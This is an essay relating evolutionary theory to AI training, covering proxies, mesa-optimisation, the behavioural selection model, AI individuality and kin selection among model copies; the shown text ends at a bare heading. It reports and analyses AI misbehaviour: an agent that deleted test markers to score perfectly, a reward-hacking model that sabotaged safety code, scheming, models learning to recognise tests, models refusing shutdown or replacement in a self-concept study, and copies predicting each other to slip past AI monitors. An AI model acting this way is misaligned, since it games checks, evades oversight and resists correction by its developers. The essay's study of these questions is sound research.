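Think of a plant whose seeds can sprout early or late, in a place where early sprouting succeeds in 80 per cent of years. A lineage that always sprouted early would die out in the first bad year. In the long run the best lineage sprouts early 80 per cent of the time. Lo and Zhao call the growth that any other lineage gives up its growth regret. Let p be the probability that the first action succeeds and f the fraction of the lineage that takes it. Then

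growth regret = p × log(p/f) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p)/(1 − f))

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the environment and the lineage's behaviour. The same measure of mismatch appears in the formula for free energy. If p is 0.8 and half the seeds sprout early, the divergence is 0.376 − 0.183, or about 0.19. This compounds, so after ten generations the best lineage would typically be about seven times as large as this one.

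Lo and Zhao then let the environment change and compare three ways of adapting. A small group in the population already behaves in the new optimal way. In Darwinian adaptation, each individual's behaviour is fixed, and the population improves only as that group grows. In Lamarckian adaptation, the rest also learn, closing a fixed fraction of their remaining gap to the optimal behaviour in each generation, and pass on what they learned. Ordinary training resembles Lamarckian adaptation, since every update starts from the weights the previous one produced. In agent-directed adaptation, the learners first generate several variants of their behaviour, and an outside evaluator picks the best.

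The table shows averages from 200,000 simulated histories. The probability p moved from 0.4 to 0.6, and one individual in 10,000 started with the optimal behaviour. Learning closed a tenth of the gap per generation, and a single variant could close up to half of it.

| Kind of adaptation | Generations until 1 per cent of the regret was left |
|---|---|
| Darwinian | 145 |
| Lamarckian | 22 |
| Agent-directed, one variant | 6.2 |
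| Agent-directed, ten variants | 3.9 |

The ranking holds in the long run only if learning closes more than a fraction 1 − e^(−Δ) of the gap per generation, where Δ is the growth regret of the old behaviour in the new environment. For the plants, if the old behaviour was 0.5 and the new optimum is 0.8, the threshold is about 17.5 per cent. Below it, Lamarckian adaptation is eventually slower than Darwinian, because learning makes the two groups more alike and leaves selection with less to act on.

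The model's assumptions favour the faster methods. It has no mutation, so a Darwinian population with no well-adapted members would never adapt. Learning and search always move toward the target, though by an uncertain distance. Lo and Zhao's ranking therefore shows what inherited learning and search add when they work, and the figures in the table are not forecasts for real AI systems.

The result about mistaken targets is more important for the comparison with evolution. Suppose the evaluator's target is 0.3 when the right behaviour is 0.8. A lineage that starts at 0.5 will move steadily toward 0.3, and generating more variants gets it there sooner. Measured against the evaluator's target, the lineage's regret shrinks toward zero, while its true regret rises from 0.19 to 0.53.

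In the model, natural selection can eventually correct the mistake, because members that kept the optimal behaviour leave more offspring however the evaluator rates them. This can take a very long time if the target is only slightly wrong. With a target of 0.75 instead of 0.8, the correct lineage would need about 330 generations to grow tenfold relative to the other. An ordinary training run has no second lineage to take over, so any correction has to come from people or from tests that do not share the evaluator's mistake.

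Lo and Zhao mention two AI systems that show how much the evaluator matters. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that roughly 10,000 of its agents, working for about 88 hours, had produced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem. Proof-checking software can confirm every step of such a solution, so a wrong one is unlikely to be accepted. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system of agents that rewrite their own code, one agent was supposed to stop making up results from tools it had never used. It got a perfect score by deleting the markers that the test used to detect made-up results.

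### Whether shared mathematics implies shared motives

Price's equation applies to pebbles in a sieve. If a pebble has a fitness of 1 when it stays in and 0 when it falls through, the equation correctly gives the rise in average size from the covariance of fitness with size. Frank's law also covers the Kalman filter, a standard method for tracking a moving object from noisy measurements. Nobody thinks that the pebbles or the filter have drives like those of animals. So the fact that gradient descent and natural selection are both cases of Frank's law cannot by itself be evidence that trained networks have such drives.

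Grimmer describes a closer correspondence, in which the network's weights correspond to the average genotype of a lineage. This does not help apply theories of evolved agency to trained networks either. It is individual organisms, whose genotypes vary around that average, that eat, flee and reproduce, and ordinary training has no counterpart to them.

The mathematics does not help rule drives out either. Zador and LeCun argued that AI systems lack a survival instinct because they never went through natural selection. But the trait in the example could be anything, including a readiness to keep running. If a network's score rose by 1/3 for each unit of that readiness, gradient descent would strengthen it by the same amount as selection would. If the score did not depend on it, neither process would act on it directly, although it could still change through noise or as a side effect of other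 changes.

The outcome therefore depends on which behaviours raised the score during training. A programming agent whose tasks end when it submits its work gets no extra score for staying in operation afterwards. If another agent gets no score when a certain process stops before the work is complete, training would reinforce whatever kept the process going. That might be a narrow habit of restarting the process or a general tendency to resist interruption. Both could get the same score on every training task, in which case neither the Price equation nor Frank's law gives any reason to expect one over the other.

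## Where the goals of organisms and trained networks come from

Engineers write the objective used to train a network, but nobody writes the learned goal by hand. The training algorithm strengthens whatever tendencies raise the score, including some that no engineer thought of. The common claim that natural selection gave organisms their goals and engineers give machines theirs is therefore misleading about trained networks, though it is true of a cleaning robot whose engineer wrote a rule sending it to the charger.

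Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish what a system was optimised to do from what it optimises for. For example, people design bottle caps to keep water in the bottle, but a bottle cap has no goal. Hubinger and colleagues call a system an "optimiser" only if it searches through possible actions or plans and picks those that score well by a standard represented inside it. Training can produce a network of this kind, which they call a mesa-optimiser, because planning is a good way to solve many tasks. The standard inside the network may differ from the training objective.

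Suppose developers reward an agent for reaching the door of a maze, and every door in training is red. An agent that heads for doors will earn the same reward as one that heads for red things. In a new maze with a blue door and a red chair, the first agent goes to the door and the second goes to the chair. The second agent still navigates well, so its skill has carried over to the new maze, but it isn't pursuing the goal the developers intended.

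Redness is a proxy here. It correlated with the training objective, and the agent learned to pursue it instead. Organisms also pursue many proxies, and experiments with simulated animals help explain why.

### Why evolution favours proxies

A mouse cannot want to maximise its fitness, because it has no concept of fitness. It wants food, warmth and mates, which have usually led to offspring. Mice have these proxy goals partly because they lack the concept of fitness, and partly because proxies can produce more offspring than a direct reward for having offspring would.

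In 1991, the computer scientists David Ackley and Michael Littman simulated creatures that each had two small neural networks. One network chose the creature's actions. The other evaluated its situation, and the creature learned during its life to act in ways that improved the evaluation. Evolution set the starting weights of both networks, and the researchers did not specify what was good for the creatures. A creature whose inherited evaluation network favored harmful things would learn to seek them out and probably die early. Populations that could both learn and evolve survived better than populations that could do only one.

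Singh, Lewis and colleagues (2010), in *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, asked which reward a learning agent should have if the aim is high fitness. One of their simulated worlds has three dead-end corridors, with a worm at the end of one. The agent cannot see the worm until reaching it. When the agent eats the worm, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms eaten in a life of 10,000 steps. The table shows the averages over 200 simulated worlds.

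| What the agent gets reward for | Worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating | 1.1 |
| Nothing, so that it moves at random | 60.5 |
| Eating, and doing things it has not done recently in the same place | 408.7 |

The agent rewarded for eating did worst because its learning method treated what it could currently observe as complete information about its environment. After finding a worm, it predicted more worms in the same place and got stuck there. A reward for novelty kept it moving from corridor to corridor. The best reward the researchers found gave novelty a weight of 0.989 and eating a weight of 0.147.

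The search included the reward for eating, so the best reward it found could not have done worse. The important result is how much better it did, which depends on the agent's limitations. Singh and colleagues quote the economists Samuelson and Swinkels, who argue that an agent that fully understood how the world works would do best by trying to maximise its number of descendants. Real animals lack that understanding, so they leave more descendants when intermediate steps are rewarded.

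In a second world, the food was inside closed boxes and escaped unless the agent ate it immediately after opening one. Singh and colleagues tried 54,000 reward functions, and the best ones rewarded opening a box as well as eating. In one version, there was no food for the first half of the agent's life. Agents with the best reward function played with the boxes anyway and were ready when the food arrived. Other reward functions made agents keep both boxes open even more of the time, but those agents neglected to eat. A proxy that helps at one strength can therefore do harm at a greater strength, even in the same environment.

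Developers also use proxies when they write training objectives. They can't wait ten years to find out whether a program is easy to maintain, so they reward a programming agent for passing tests. This leaves a gap between what they want and what they reward, and AI safety researchers call closing it outer alignment. Inner alignment means closing the gap in the maze example, between what developers reward and what the agent learns to pursue. A programming agent could have both gaps if the tests were poor and it learned to pursue something that only correlated with passing them.

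### The argument from contraception

Many people who worry about AI use human evolution as their main example of the second gap. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Natural selection favoured those of our ancestors who left the most descendants.
2. It did not give people a general desire to leave descendants. It gave them desires for sex, food, company and status.
3. For most of history, people who acted on these desires had children.
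4. People invented contraception, and many now satisfy the same desires while having few children or none.
5. Training favours networks that score well, much as selection favoured people who left descendants.
6. A network may therefore acquire desires that led to high scores in training, and may act on them later in ways that its developers would hate.

Hubinger and colleagues use the decision not to have children as an illustration, and in a footnote they call the comparison only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, an existence proof. The example is hard to fault as an existence proof, since it shows that a process that selects for one thing can produce an agent that wants another. It does not show how often this happens or how much the two things will differ.

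Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares draw a much stronger conclusion in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which has a chapter called "You Don't Get What You Train For". But they recognise large differences between training and evolution. The book's online supplement *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* points out that networks learn from human text and artificial tasks, while our ancestors had to cooperate and compete in small groups. The results of natural selection also had to fit in a genome of about 750 megabytes, whereas gradient descent adjusts every parameter directly.

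Yudkowsky and Soares use this last difference to argue that AI systems will not turn out as kind as people. Our ancestors benefited from looking like good friends. A genome is too small to hold a complete guide to faking friendship, so selection produced something simpler, people who really do care about their friends. Gradient descent can store an enormous number of separate patterns of conversation in a network, which makes real care less necessary. They add that even evolution seldom produces such care, and that lions, for example, routinely kill other lions' cubs.

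But the same difference weakens the argument from contraception. A genome influences an adult's desires only indirectly, so it could hardly specify a desire for descendants. Language models learn the relevant concepts directly, and any good chatbot can describe in detail what its developers want from it. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that a model has to grasp what people mean by "honesty" and "helpfulness" very early, during pretraining, so these concepts are more likely to shape its motivations than if it had learned them late.

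Yudkowsky and Soares would answer that knowing a concept does not make anyone care about it. In their example, you can learn to predict what drunk people say without getting drunk. They are right that having a concept is not enough to make it a goal, but an agent still needs the concept to learn the goal. An agent with no concept of a door could not have learned to head for doors, only for something like redness. An agent with both concepts could learn either goal, and the rest of its training determines which one it learns.

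### Is evolution the right comparison?

Quintin Pope thinks the argument compares the wrong things. In *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023), Pope estimates that a brain making at least two updates a second would make at least 1.2 billion or so in 20 years, while evolution adjusts the genome once per generation. Since an animal's learning is lost when it dies, evolution shaped only the learning process that then shaped each adult's values.

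According to Pope, it follows that people with contraceptives are not a case of a system that behaves differently after training. Nobody trained a person on the savannah and then deployed that person in a modern city. Someone who grows up in a city learns there from the start, so ancestral and modern people are two separate training runs of similar learning algorithms. Pope considers learning within one lifetime a much better comparison for AI training, which changes what each item in the argument corresponds to:

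| In people | If training resembles evolution | If training resembles a lifetime's learning |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | Training | The developers' choices of design, data and rewards |
| Reward signals in the brain | No clear counterpart | The training objective |
| What an adult values | The learned goal | The learned goal |

The right-hand column fits ordinary training better, because a network keeps what it learns. Training on long chains of reasoning is a possible exception. A model may write thousands of words of reasoning before it answers, and developers may score only the answer and discard the reasoning, much as an animal's learning is lost when it dies. But the model starts its next task with the weights that earlier tasks improved, so far less is lost between tasks than between an animal and its offspring.

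Pope's comparison does not remove the worry. Evolution fixed our liking for sweetness when sugar was scarce, and people still have it now that sugar is cheap, so at least the reward signal was carried from one environment into another. For networks, the corresponding risk is that developers write a poor training objective. Learning within a lifetime also produces a gap between reward and values. Many people know that heroin would be intensely rewarding and refuse it because of what they already care about. A network that learned in a similar way might acquire goals early in training and then avoid rewards that would change them.

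The dispute is also about what counts as evidence. Pope imagines a carmaker whose cars sometimes explode because it uses landmines as hubcaps, and argues that other carmakers can learn almost nothing from its record. He sees evolution the same way, since we know why its results came out as they did and no sensible developer would copy the cause. Zvi Mowshowitz objects in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from comparable cases, because we often understand the mechanism in such a case and it seldom applies exactly to the new one. According to a rejoinder to that response, two situations can look alike but have completely different causal structures, in which case neither teaches us anything about the other. Pope and Mowshowitz were arguing mainly about whether AI abilities will jump suddenly, but the same disagreement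 applies to goals. Pope's rule seems right where we understand the mechanism. We understand very well how gradient descent changes weights but rather poorly how those changes produce goals, so there is still some room for rough comparisons.

### Breeding, population growth and inspection

Other critics accept a comparison with evolution but think selective breeding is a better analogy than natural selection. A breeder decides which animals reproduce and what conditions they live in, much as a developer chooses the text and rewards used in training. Dogs are an encouraging example because most breeds hardly ever attack people unprompted, and the main exceptions are breeds that people selected for aggression. Compared with wolves, dogs also have smaller adrenal glands, less of the stress hormone cortisol, and a strong hormonal response to human faces. Training should also be more precise than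 breeding, since it does not depend on useful mutations arising.

However, breeders get the traits they select for, which can differ from what they would want on reflection. People who liked flat faces bred pugs that struggle to breathe. It is also hard to know what a friendly dog would do if it had far more power than its owner. It might look after its owner devotedly, or replace them with someone who played fetch with it more often. Dogs have never had that much power, so their good behaviour is little evidence of how very capable AI systems would behave.

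A third objection, made by critics in 2026, is that people have not failed at reproduction, since there are more than eight billion of us. Most people want there to be future generations much like themselves, and many want children of their own. If our ancestors had cared only about having babies, they might never have built the farms, cities and medicine that let the population grow so large. On this view, human desires served evolution's supposed goal better than an explicit desire for offspring would have.

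This objection is weaker than it looks, because selection favours variants that leave more descendants than their rivals, not large populations as such. A variant can spread even while the population shrinks. Most people today behave very differently from someone who cared only about leaving descendants. A rich man with that goal would spend his fortune on fathering and raising as many children as possible, and hardly any rich men do. People leave far more descendants than they would if they behaved at random, but far fewer than they could. Whether this counts as failure depends on the standard, but a developer would probably not be satisfied with an AI system that achieved its intended purpose only as well as modern people maximise their descendants.

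The most practical objection is that developers can test a model before they release it, look inside it, and retrain it if they dislike what they find. Evolution had no way to check early humans' attitude to contraception and correct it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* (Mallen and Shlegeris, 2025) describes one such check, an "honest test", in which developers credibly offer a model a high reward for doing something harmful. A model motivated only by reward should accept the offer, which would reveal its motivation.

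But inspection also selects for whatever passes. A model that wanted to be deployed, for whatever reason, would turn down the offer. If developers repeatedly retrain a model until it passes their tests, they may teach it to behave well in tests, or to recognise when it is being tested. Mallen and Shlegeris think this happened to some extent with Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in 2025. The protection inspection gives depends on whether developers can keep some tests, or some way of seeing inside the model, that training has not influenced.

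### What reinforcement learning selects for

Mallen and Shlegeris try to predict an AI system's motivations without relying on biology. They start from "cognitive patterns", which are computations inside a network that influence its behaviour. A pattern gains influence when it leads to behaviour that training reinforces. A motivation is a pattern that favours actions it predicts will lead to some result. It can be as small as a tendency to close every bracket in a program. They treat motivations as a way to summarise a network's behaviour and predict what it will do next, and do not claim that the network contains separate parts corresponding to beliefs and desires.

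One way to estimate how strongly training favours a motivation is to draw a diagram of causes and effects. For a programming agent, the diagram might show that the agent's actions affect how many tests the code passes, the test results affect the reward, the reward affects which patterns survive training, and the surviving patterns affect what happens after the developers release the agent. Training favours a motivation if pursuing it tends to help that motivation survive.

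The intended motivation is often not the one that does best. Suppose a task comes with ten tests, one of which is wrong and fails correct code. An agent that wants to write correct code passes nine. An agent willing to add a special case for the faulty test passes all ten and gets the higher reward. Researchers call this reward hacking. Mallen and Shlegeris describe three kinds of motivation that would lead an agent to pass all ten:

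- Fitness-seekers want reward itself, or something closely connected with it, such as keeping their influence after training.
- Schemers want something in the more distant future. The standard example is an agent that wants as many paperclips as possible and works for a high reward so that developers will deploy it.
- Kludges are collections of narrower motivations, such as passing tests when programming and pleasing the user in conversation.

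These agents might be impossible to tell apart by their behaviour during training, but could act very differently afterwards. A schemer would seek power, since power is useful for almost any long-term aim. A fitness-seeker would probably keep doing whatever its surroundings rewarded. A kludge might carry on much as before, or behave oddly in a situation unlike any in its training. *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, a follow-up to the original essay, complains that people often notice an AI system cheating on tests without asking which of these motives lies behind it.

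All three can earn the highest reward, so reward alone does not determine which one training produces. Mallen and Shlegeris discuss considerations that point in different directions. A single general motive may take fewer parameters to represent than a long list of narrow ones, which favours fitness-seekers and schemers. A schemer has to work out each time that a high reward will serve its distant aim, which counts against it if training favours speed. There are also far more possible long-term aims than ways of wanting reward, which seems to favour schemers. This last argument is weak by itself, because training does not pick goals at random, and one would need to know which goals networks learn easily. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that wanting reward is plausible because it is a simple goal that needs no unnecessary reasoning about means, and that other kinds of fitness-seeking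 are plausible for the same reason.

Training does not push every network to the highest possible reward. According to Mallen and Shlegeris, many current models probably finish reinforcement learning without trying certain cheats that would have raised their scores. Because an algorithm cannot reinforce an action that the model never takes, these models remain closer to what they learned in pretraining. This is one reason to doubt that reinforcement learning automatically produces an agent that wants reward above all else.

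An experiment at Anthropic in 2025 shows how a learned tendency can depart from the training objective. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat on programming tasks and trained it by reinforcement learning on tasks where the cheats worked. It learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that nobody had rewarded, including trying to sabotage code for safety research. Further training on ordinary conversations made it behave well in chat but did not fully remove the misbehavior when it worked as an agent. Mallen and Shlegeris cite this model as an example of context-dependent motivation, since it was motivated to cheat when programming and seemed well-behaved in chat.

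The researchers also tried telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable. It still learned to cheat, but the wider misbehaviour largely disappeared. A score that counts only passed tests is the same with or without that instruction, so it cannot explain the difference by itself. A plausible explanation is that the model learned from human writing during pretraining that people who cheat often do other bad things, while people who bend the rules of a game with permission usually don't. The experiment does not show how often such misbehaviour would arise by itself, because the researchers deliberately taught the model about the cheats.

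Some evidence also suggests that a model's goals can vary with context. Mallen and Shlegeris report that Claude 3 Opus, an Anthropic model from 2024, rarely schemes, but does so for the sake of animal welfare in certain situations that concern animals, and to avoid harm in certain others. Alternatively, the model may have both goals throughout, with each situation bringing out one of them. In either case, one instance of scheming does not show that a model has a single overriding goal.

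The behavioural selection model has acknowledged limits. It treats motivations as fixed by training, but an agent that reflects on its aims might revise them. The follow-up suggests that reflection could even be the main cause of an AI system's motivations. It also points out that much of what people want comes from culture rather than from selection among their ancestors. AI systems that share notes and memories could develop something similar after release, although the follow-up describes current systems as still too unstable over long stretches of work for this to go very far. What a network learns at one stage of training also affects what it tries at the next. If developers catch and penalise a crude cheat early, the network may never discover a subtler one that training would have rewarded. Predicting its motivations would then require knowing its training history as well as the final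 objective.

### Can training give a network goals of its own?

So far "learned goal" has meant only what a network tends to bring about. Some philosophers require more than a tendency to attribute a goal, and self-maintenance theorists require an intrinsic norm. In *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* (2022), Butlin offers a different standard, based on how the system came to behave as it does. He starts from a widely held theory in the philosophy of biology, on which a trait's function is the effect that caused selection to preserve it. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but selection preserved them because they pump, so pumping is their function. A heart is therefore malfunctioning if it stops pumping, but not if it beats silently.

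Butlin argues that learning from feedback can give things functions in the same way. Training keeps the combinations of weights that have the right effects and changes the others. If part of an image classifier responds to pandas, and training preserved it because that response led to correct labels, its function is to detect pandas. This is true even if no engineer planned that part or knows it exists.

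However, something can have a function without having a goal, as a heart does. Butlin thinks the same is true of AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012. On Butlin's account, an agent has to learn to do things because of what they make possible later. During training, AlexNet labels a picture and then receives the correct label, but its answer has no influence on which picture comes next.

Reinforcement learning can teach this. Take a method called Q-learning, in which a system keeps an estimate of how much reward will eventually follow from each action in each situation. After every action, it corrects the estimate by a fraction of

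reward received + γ × estimated value of the best next action − old estimate

where γ is the discount factor. Suppose an agent in a video game can pick up a coin worth 1 point or a key worth nothing. The key opens a door to a treasure worth 10 points. At first the key seems worthless. Once the agent has found the treasure a few times, its estimate for opening the door approaches 10. If γ is 0.9, the estimate for taking the key then climbs toward 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9, and the agent begins to leave the coin and take the key. It takes the key because of what the key leads to, which AlexNet could never learn to do with its labels.

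Butlin concludes that systems trained by reinforcement learning can have goals but that purely predictive language models do not, because a model's predictions during pretraining never affect its next input. By the same standard, language models also trained by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks should count as agents, and should remain agents after their weights are frozen, because their behaviour still results from the right kind of learning.

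By this standard, two systems can behave the same way though only one is an agent, an odd consequence that Butlin accepts. Someone could record everything a reinforcement learner does and train a second network to copy it by ordinary supervised learning. On Butlin's account, the copy would not be an agent, because its own training was never sensitive to what its actions led to. This distinction would be useless to a person dealing with the two systems, since both would take the key. It matters more for deciding whether a system's goals are its own or merely reflect those of whoever produced its training data.

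Barandiaran and Almendros would object that even the reinforcement learner's goals belong to its developers, who chose the reward. Butlin sets such theories aside as more specifically biological, and does not require a system to maintain itself. A defender of Butlin could add that animals did not choose their reward signals either. But this makes networks comparable to animals only if a history of selection or learning is enough to give a system goals, which self-maintenance theorists deny.

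Butlin's goals can also differ from learned goals as AI safety researchers understand them. The agent that chases red things learned to do so because this earned it reward for reaching doors. On Butlin's account, its goal is still reward, and it fails by its own standard when it passes the blue door and stops at the red chair. Butlin says explicitly that the account is not meant to describe what someone has in mind when acting. To predict that the agent will go to the chair, an observer needs to know what it learned to pursue, which can't be determined from its reward during training.

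## Copying, individuality and death

A company can duplicate a trained network, including any goals it has learned, by copying its file of weights, and the copy needs no further training. Animals cannot be copied this way. Much of what biologists say about survival, parenthood and helping relatives assumes that an individual is in one place at a time and that its death is final, so these conclusions need checking before anyone applies them to networks.

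### One body, one history, no backup

A fox has one body with a continuous history from egg to death. What it has learned about its territory exists only in its brain. It also reproduces through a bottleneck, since each cub starts as a single cell.

All the cells in a fox descend from one fertilised egg and carry nearly the same genes, so a liver cell usually has little to gain by outbreeding its neighbours. This single-cell bottleneck also means that a mutation in the egg reaches every cell of the new animal, which lets selection compare whole foxes. Rainey (2023), in *Major evolutionary transitions in individuality between humans and AI*, describes how a bottleneck could turn loose cells into a new unit of selection. In Rainey's example, bacteria that need oxygen grow in mats at the surface of a pond, each mat attached to a reed. A mat eventually grows too heavy and dies, and a cell from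 another mat colonises the empty reed. Because one cell founds each mat, new mats resemble the ones they came from. Long-lasting mats leave more successors, so cells that grow slowly and make more glue can eventually outcompete cells that divide faster.

None of this applies to trained networks. The same weights can run on thousands of machines at once and are easy to back up. Engineers can pause an agent, restore an earlier state and run it forward twice, which gives two agents with the same past. They can sometimes also merge networks by averaging the weights of two versions trained separately from the same starting point. Copying also skips the bottleneck, because the copy keeps everything the original had learned, whereas a fox cub doesn't inherit its mother's knowledge of her territory. Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026), writing about how courts could identify which AI system caused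 a harm, add that a "single" agent is often already an ensemble of instances based on several models.

Some organisms are nearly as hard to divide into individuals as neural networks are. Pando, a grove of aspens in Utah, has about 47,000 genetically identical trunks growing from one root system. Felling one trunk leaves the others standing, so whether the trunk or the whole grove counts as the individual depends on the purpose. Jan Kulveit uses this example in *The Pando Problem* to argue that individuality in AI systems is often more like that of plants than that of people.

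### What the individual might be

Suppose a company moves an assistant to a new model but keeps its name, manner and notes about each user, then deletes the old weights. Whether anything has died depends on what one takes the assistant to be.

| Candidate | Death | Reproduction | Self-preservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights | Deletion of the last copy, or retraining that changes them | Copying the file, with or without further training | Keeping a copy safe and avoiding retraining |
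| A running instance | The process stops | A second process starts from the same state | Keeping this process going, even if an identical one could take over |
| A conversation | The user deletes it or never returns | The user branches it, or pastes its text into a new session | Prolonging the exchange, or getting the user to save it |
| A persona | No model produces it any more | Another model or session takes it on, from a prompt or from training | Getting people to save and share descriptions of it |
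| An agent with memory files | Loss of the files | Copying the files to another machine | Protecting the files, even through a change of model |

A running instance and a conversation are different things. A server process usually handles many conversations at once, and successive replies in one conversation may come from different machines. Nothing needs to run between messages, so a user can return after a month and continue where they left off.

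The same weights can support more than one persona, such as the polite character Claude and a sneaky one that Kulveit calls Fraud. Kulveit thinks developers could probably recreate a character fairly faithfully by fine-tuning a different model on enough data. But even within one model, a persona may not stay the same. *CoMPASS* (2026), a benchmark of how chatbots respond to users who seek an emotional bond with them, cites research showing that personas drift over long conversations, including those with emotionally vulnerable users.

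People who love an AI persona disagree about whether moving it to another system would preserve it. In July 2026, at least two large Chinese platforms shut down the companions that users had built on them. 姜 (2026), in *我的AI恋人，消失在这个夏天* ("My AI lover disappeared this summer"), interviewed more than ten people about their AI partners. Some users exported huge chat logs into programs on their own computers, hoping to keep the companion alive. Others felt that a companion moved this way would no longer be the same one, and let it go.

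The individual could also be larger than anything in the table. Kulveit suggests it could be a whole family of models, or even all frontier AI systems together, since these systems have similar training and sometimes act alike without coordinating. Rainey imagines a unit made of people and machines. If children received copies of the algorithms on their parents' AI devices, family lines could differ in how well the person and the device worked together, and selection could act on the pair.

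None of these answers is correct for every purpose. Training changes the weights, so they are the place to look for what training favoured. Finding out what a system will protect requires studying what its behaviour tends to preserve. For example, the "Escape Pod" protocol in OpenLife would have preserved the agents' files. It could hardly have moved the weights of agents that ran on Claude, Gemini or GPT, because the companies keep those weights private. When a model in an experiment acts to avoid replacement, researchers likewise have to establish what its actions would have preserved.

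### What models treat as themselves

Hao and Ho (2026), in *The Role of Self-Concept In Language Models*, changed what models call "I" and looked at what else changed. They further trained five open-weight models on 1,200 short dialogues about what the model is and when it ends. In one version, "I" meant the weights, which end when no copy exists. In others, it meant the running process, the model family, the model's goal or its preferences. Hao and Ho filtered out any dialogue that expressed a wish, an intention or a value judgment.

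They then described situations and asked the models to choose between options. A model refused more often than before when a maintainer proposed to end the thing it had learned to call itself. Refusals rose by 52 percentage points for the running process, 45 for the weights, 27 for the family, 24 for preferences and only 8 for the goal. Resistance to ending other things mostly fell. The table shows the models' answers to questions about copies, in per cent.

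| What "I" means | Says an identical deployment is itself | Accepts replacement by an identical deployment | Accepts replacement by an unrelated one | Approves making an extra copy of itself |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | under 1 | 47 | 58 | 15 |
| Weights | 70 | 74 | 18 | 53 |
| Model family | 39 | 74 | 28 | 42 |
| Goal | 80 | 95 | 52 | 43 |
| Preferences | 83 | 84 | 13 | 45 |
| Running process | 0 | 11 | 5 | 24 |

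Models that identified with their weights often refused to have them deleted, but usually agreed to a shutdown if the same weights would continue elsewhere. Models that identified with a running process refused in both cases, since the process would stop either way. The increase in the last column is more surprising, because the extra copy would have done nothing useful. But part of that increase was indiscriminate, since after the extra training models also approved copying an unrelated system 13 to 29 per cent of the time, up from zero.

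A similar pattern appeared when the models could configure a more capable successor. In 96 per cent of cases, models without the extra training chose a successor that followed the operator. Models that identified with their family, goal or preferences chose a continuation of themselves about as often as they chose a successor that followed the operator.

Hao and Ho conclude that a tendency to self-propagation can arise without any goal, just from telling a model what it is. But the training may only have changed what an existing tendency is directed at. Models learn from human writing that people resist death, and even without the extra training these models rejected about half of the proposed replacements. The results also all come from multiple-choice questions about imaginary situations. No model had access to its own weights or to any tools, so the experiment measures stated choices and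 doesn't show how the models would act.

### Would copies help each other?

Biologists explain much of the help that animals give their relatives by kin selection. A gene that makes an animal help a relative can spread even if helping is costly, because the relative may carry the same gene. William Hamilton worked out the condition in the 1960s:

r × b > c

Here c is the number of offspring the helper gives up, b is the number the relative gains, and r is how closely the two are related. For full siblings r is one half, so the sibling must gain more than twice what the helper loses. For an exact copy r is 1, so any gain larger than the loss is enough.

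This seems to imply that copies of a network will cooperate as closely as the cells of a body. The implication fails if the population contains only copies, because r measures how much likelier the relative is to carry the gene than a random member of the population:

r = (chance that the relative carries the gene − share of the population that carries it) ÷ (1 − share of the population that carries it)

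If a simplified organism inherits its version of a gene from one parent or the other, and a tenth of the population has the helping version, a helper's sibling has a 50 per cent chance of having inherited the same parent's version. Otherwise, it still has a 10 per cent chance of having the helping version. Its total chance is therefore 0.55, and its relatedness to the helper, r, is (0.55 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or one half. For an exact copy, r is (1 − 0.1) ÷ (1 − 0.1), or 1. If everyone already has the helping version, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Selection can then neither favour helping nor remove it, because there is no variation left. The same is true when a company runs a million identical instances of one model.

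Variation returns when different models share a pool of machines, and high relatedness then favours helping only if the help reaches relatives. Suppose a company runs models A and B in equal numbers and gives more machines to whichever finishes more tasks. An instance of A can give up one task to help another instance finish 1.5 extra. If it helps only copies of A, then A gains a net half a task each time. If it helps any instance that requests help, half of the help goes to B. On average, A then gains 0.75 tasks and loses 1, while B gains 0.75 without giving up any.

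Hamilton's rule describes what selection favours over generations. It does not imply that two copies of a network will recognise each other and cooperate. Aphids in a colony are often clones, yet only a small minority of aphid species have soldiers that die defending the others.

Kinship has no role in the ordinary training of networks, but shared reward could take its place. *Different senses in which two AIs can be “the same”* gives the example of two copies of GPT that work on different parts of a mathematics problem and get a reward only if their combined work solves it. Developers could also train Claude and GPT to take turns as if they were a single player. Training would favour teamwork in both cases, although Claude and GPT do not share weights. By the same logic, two copies trained to beat each other at poker would learn to exploit each other.

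Kulveit proposes another substitute, which depends on similar reasoning. If you hold a toothpick in each hand, it is hard to make your hands fence for real, because whatever controls one hand knows too much about the other. Similarly, two copies of a model may each be able to predict the other by considering what it would do itself. This matters for safety schemes that use one AI system to catch another misbehaving, particularly if both run on the same weights. Copies can still have opposed goals if their instructions differ. For example, a seller's agent and a buyer's agent may run on identical weights and bargain hard over the price of a car.

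### Networks that would die with their hardware

A trained network can be copied exactly because engineers keep software separate from hardware. Every digital chip of a given type does the same arithmetic, so any of them can run the same weights. In 2022, Hinton suggested that engineers might give up this separation in future networks to save energy. The networks could learn on cheap analogue circuits that differ slightly from one another, and each network's weights would adapt to its particular circuit. If a connection let through 5 per cent too much current, training would set its weight a little lower to compensate. On another chip the same weight would be wrong, and with billions of such errors the network would probably not work.

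Hinton calls this mortal computation. *Consciousness qua Mortal Computation* (2024) quotes him as saying that the computation "dies with the hardware", whereas ordinary software is immortal in the sense that it can run on another machine. *Mortal Computation* (2023), which Friston co-wrote, compares this to the loss of an organism's knowledge when the organism can no longer maintain itself, and argues that artificial general intelligence may require mortal computation.

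A mortal network would have one piece of hardware, one history and no backup, so there would be little doubt about what counted as its death. This would not give it a drive to stay alive, because it would have no ancestors that survived by avoiding death, and an analogue chip can sit unused for years without having to rebuild itself. However, a mortal network with a goal would have more reason to protect its hardware than a present-day model has, since no copy could take over its work. Some of its knowledge could outlast it if engineers trained a second network to imitate its answers, although the second network would learn only what those answers revealed.

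### Personas that spread between users

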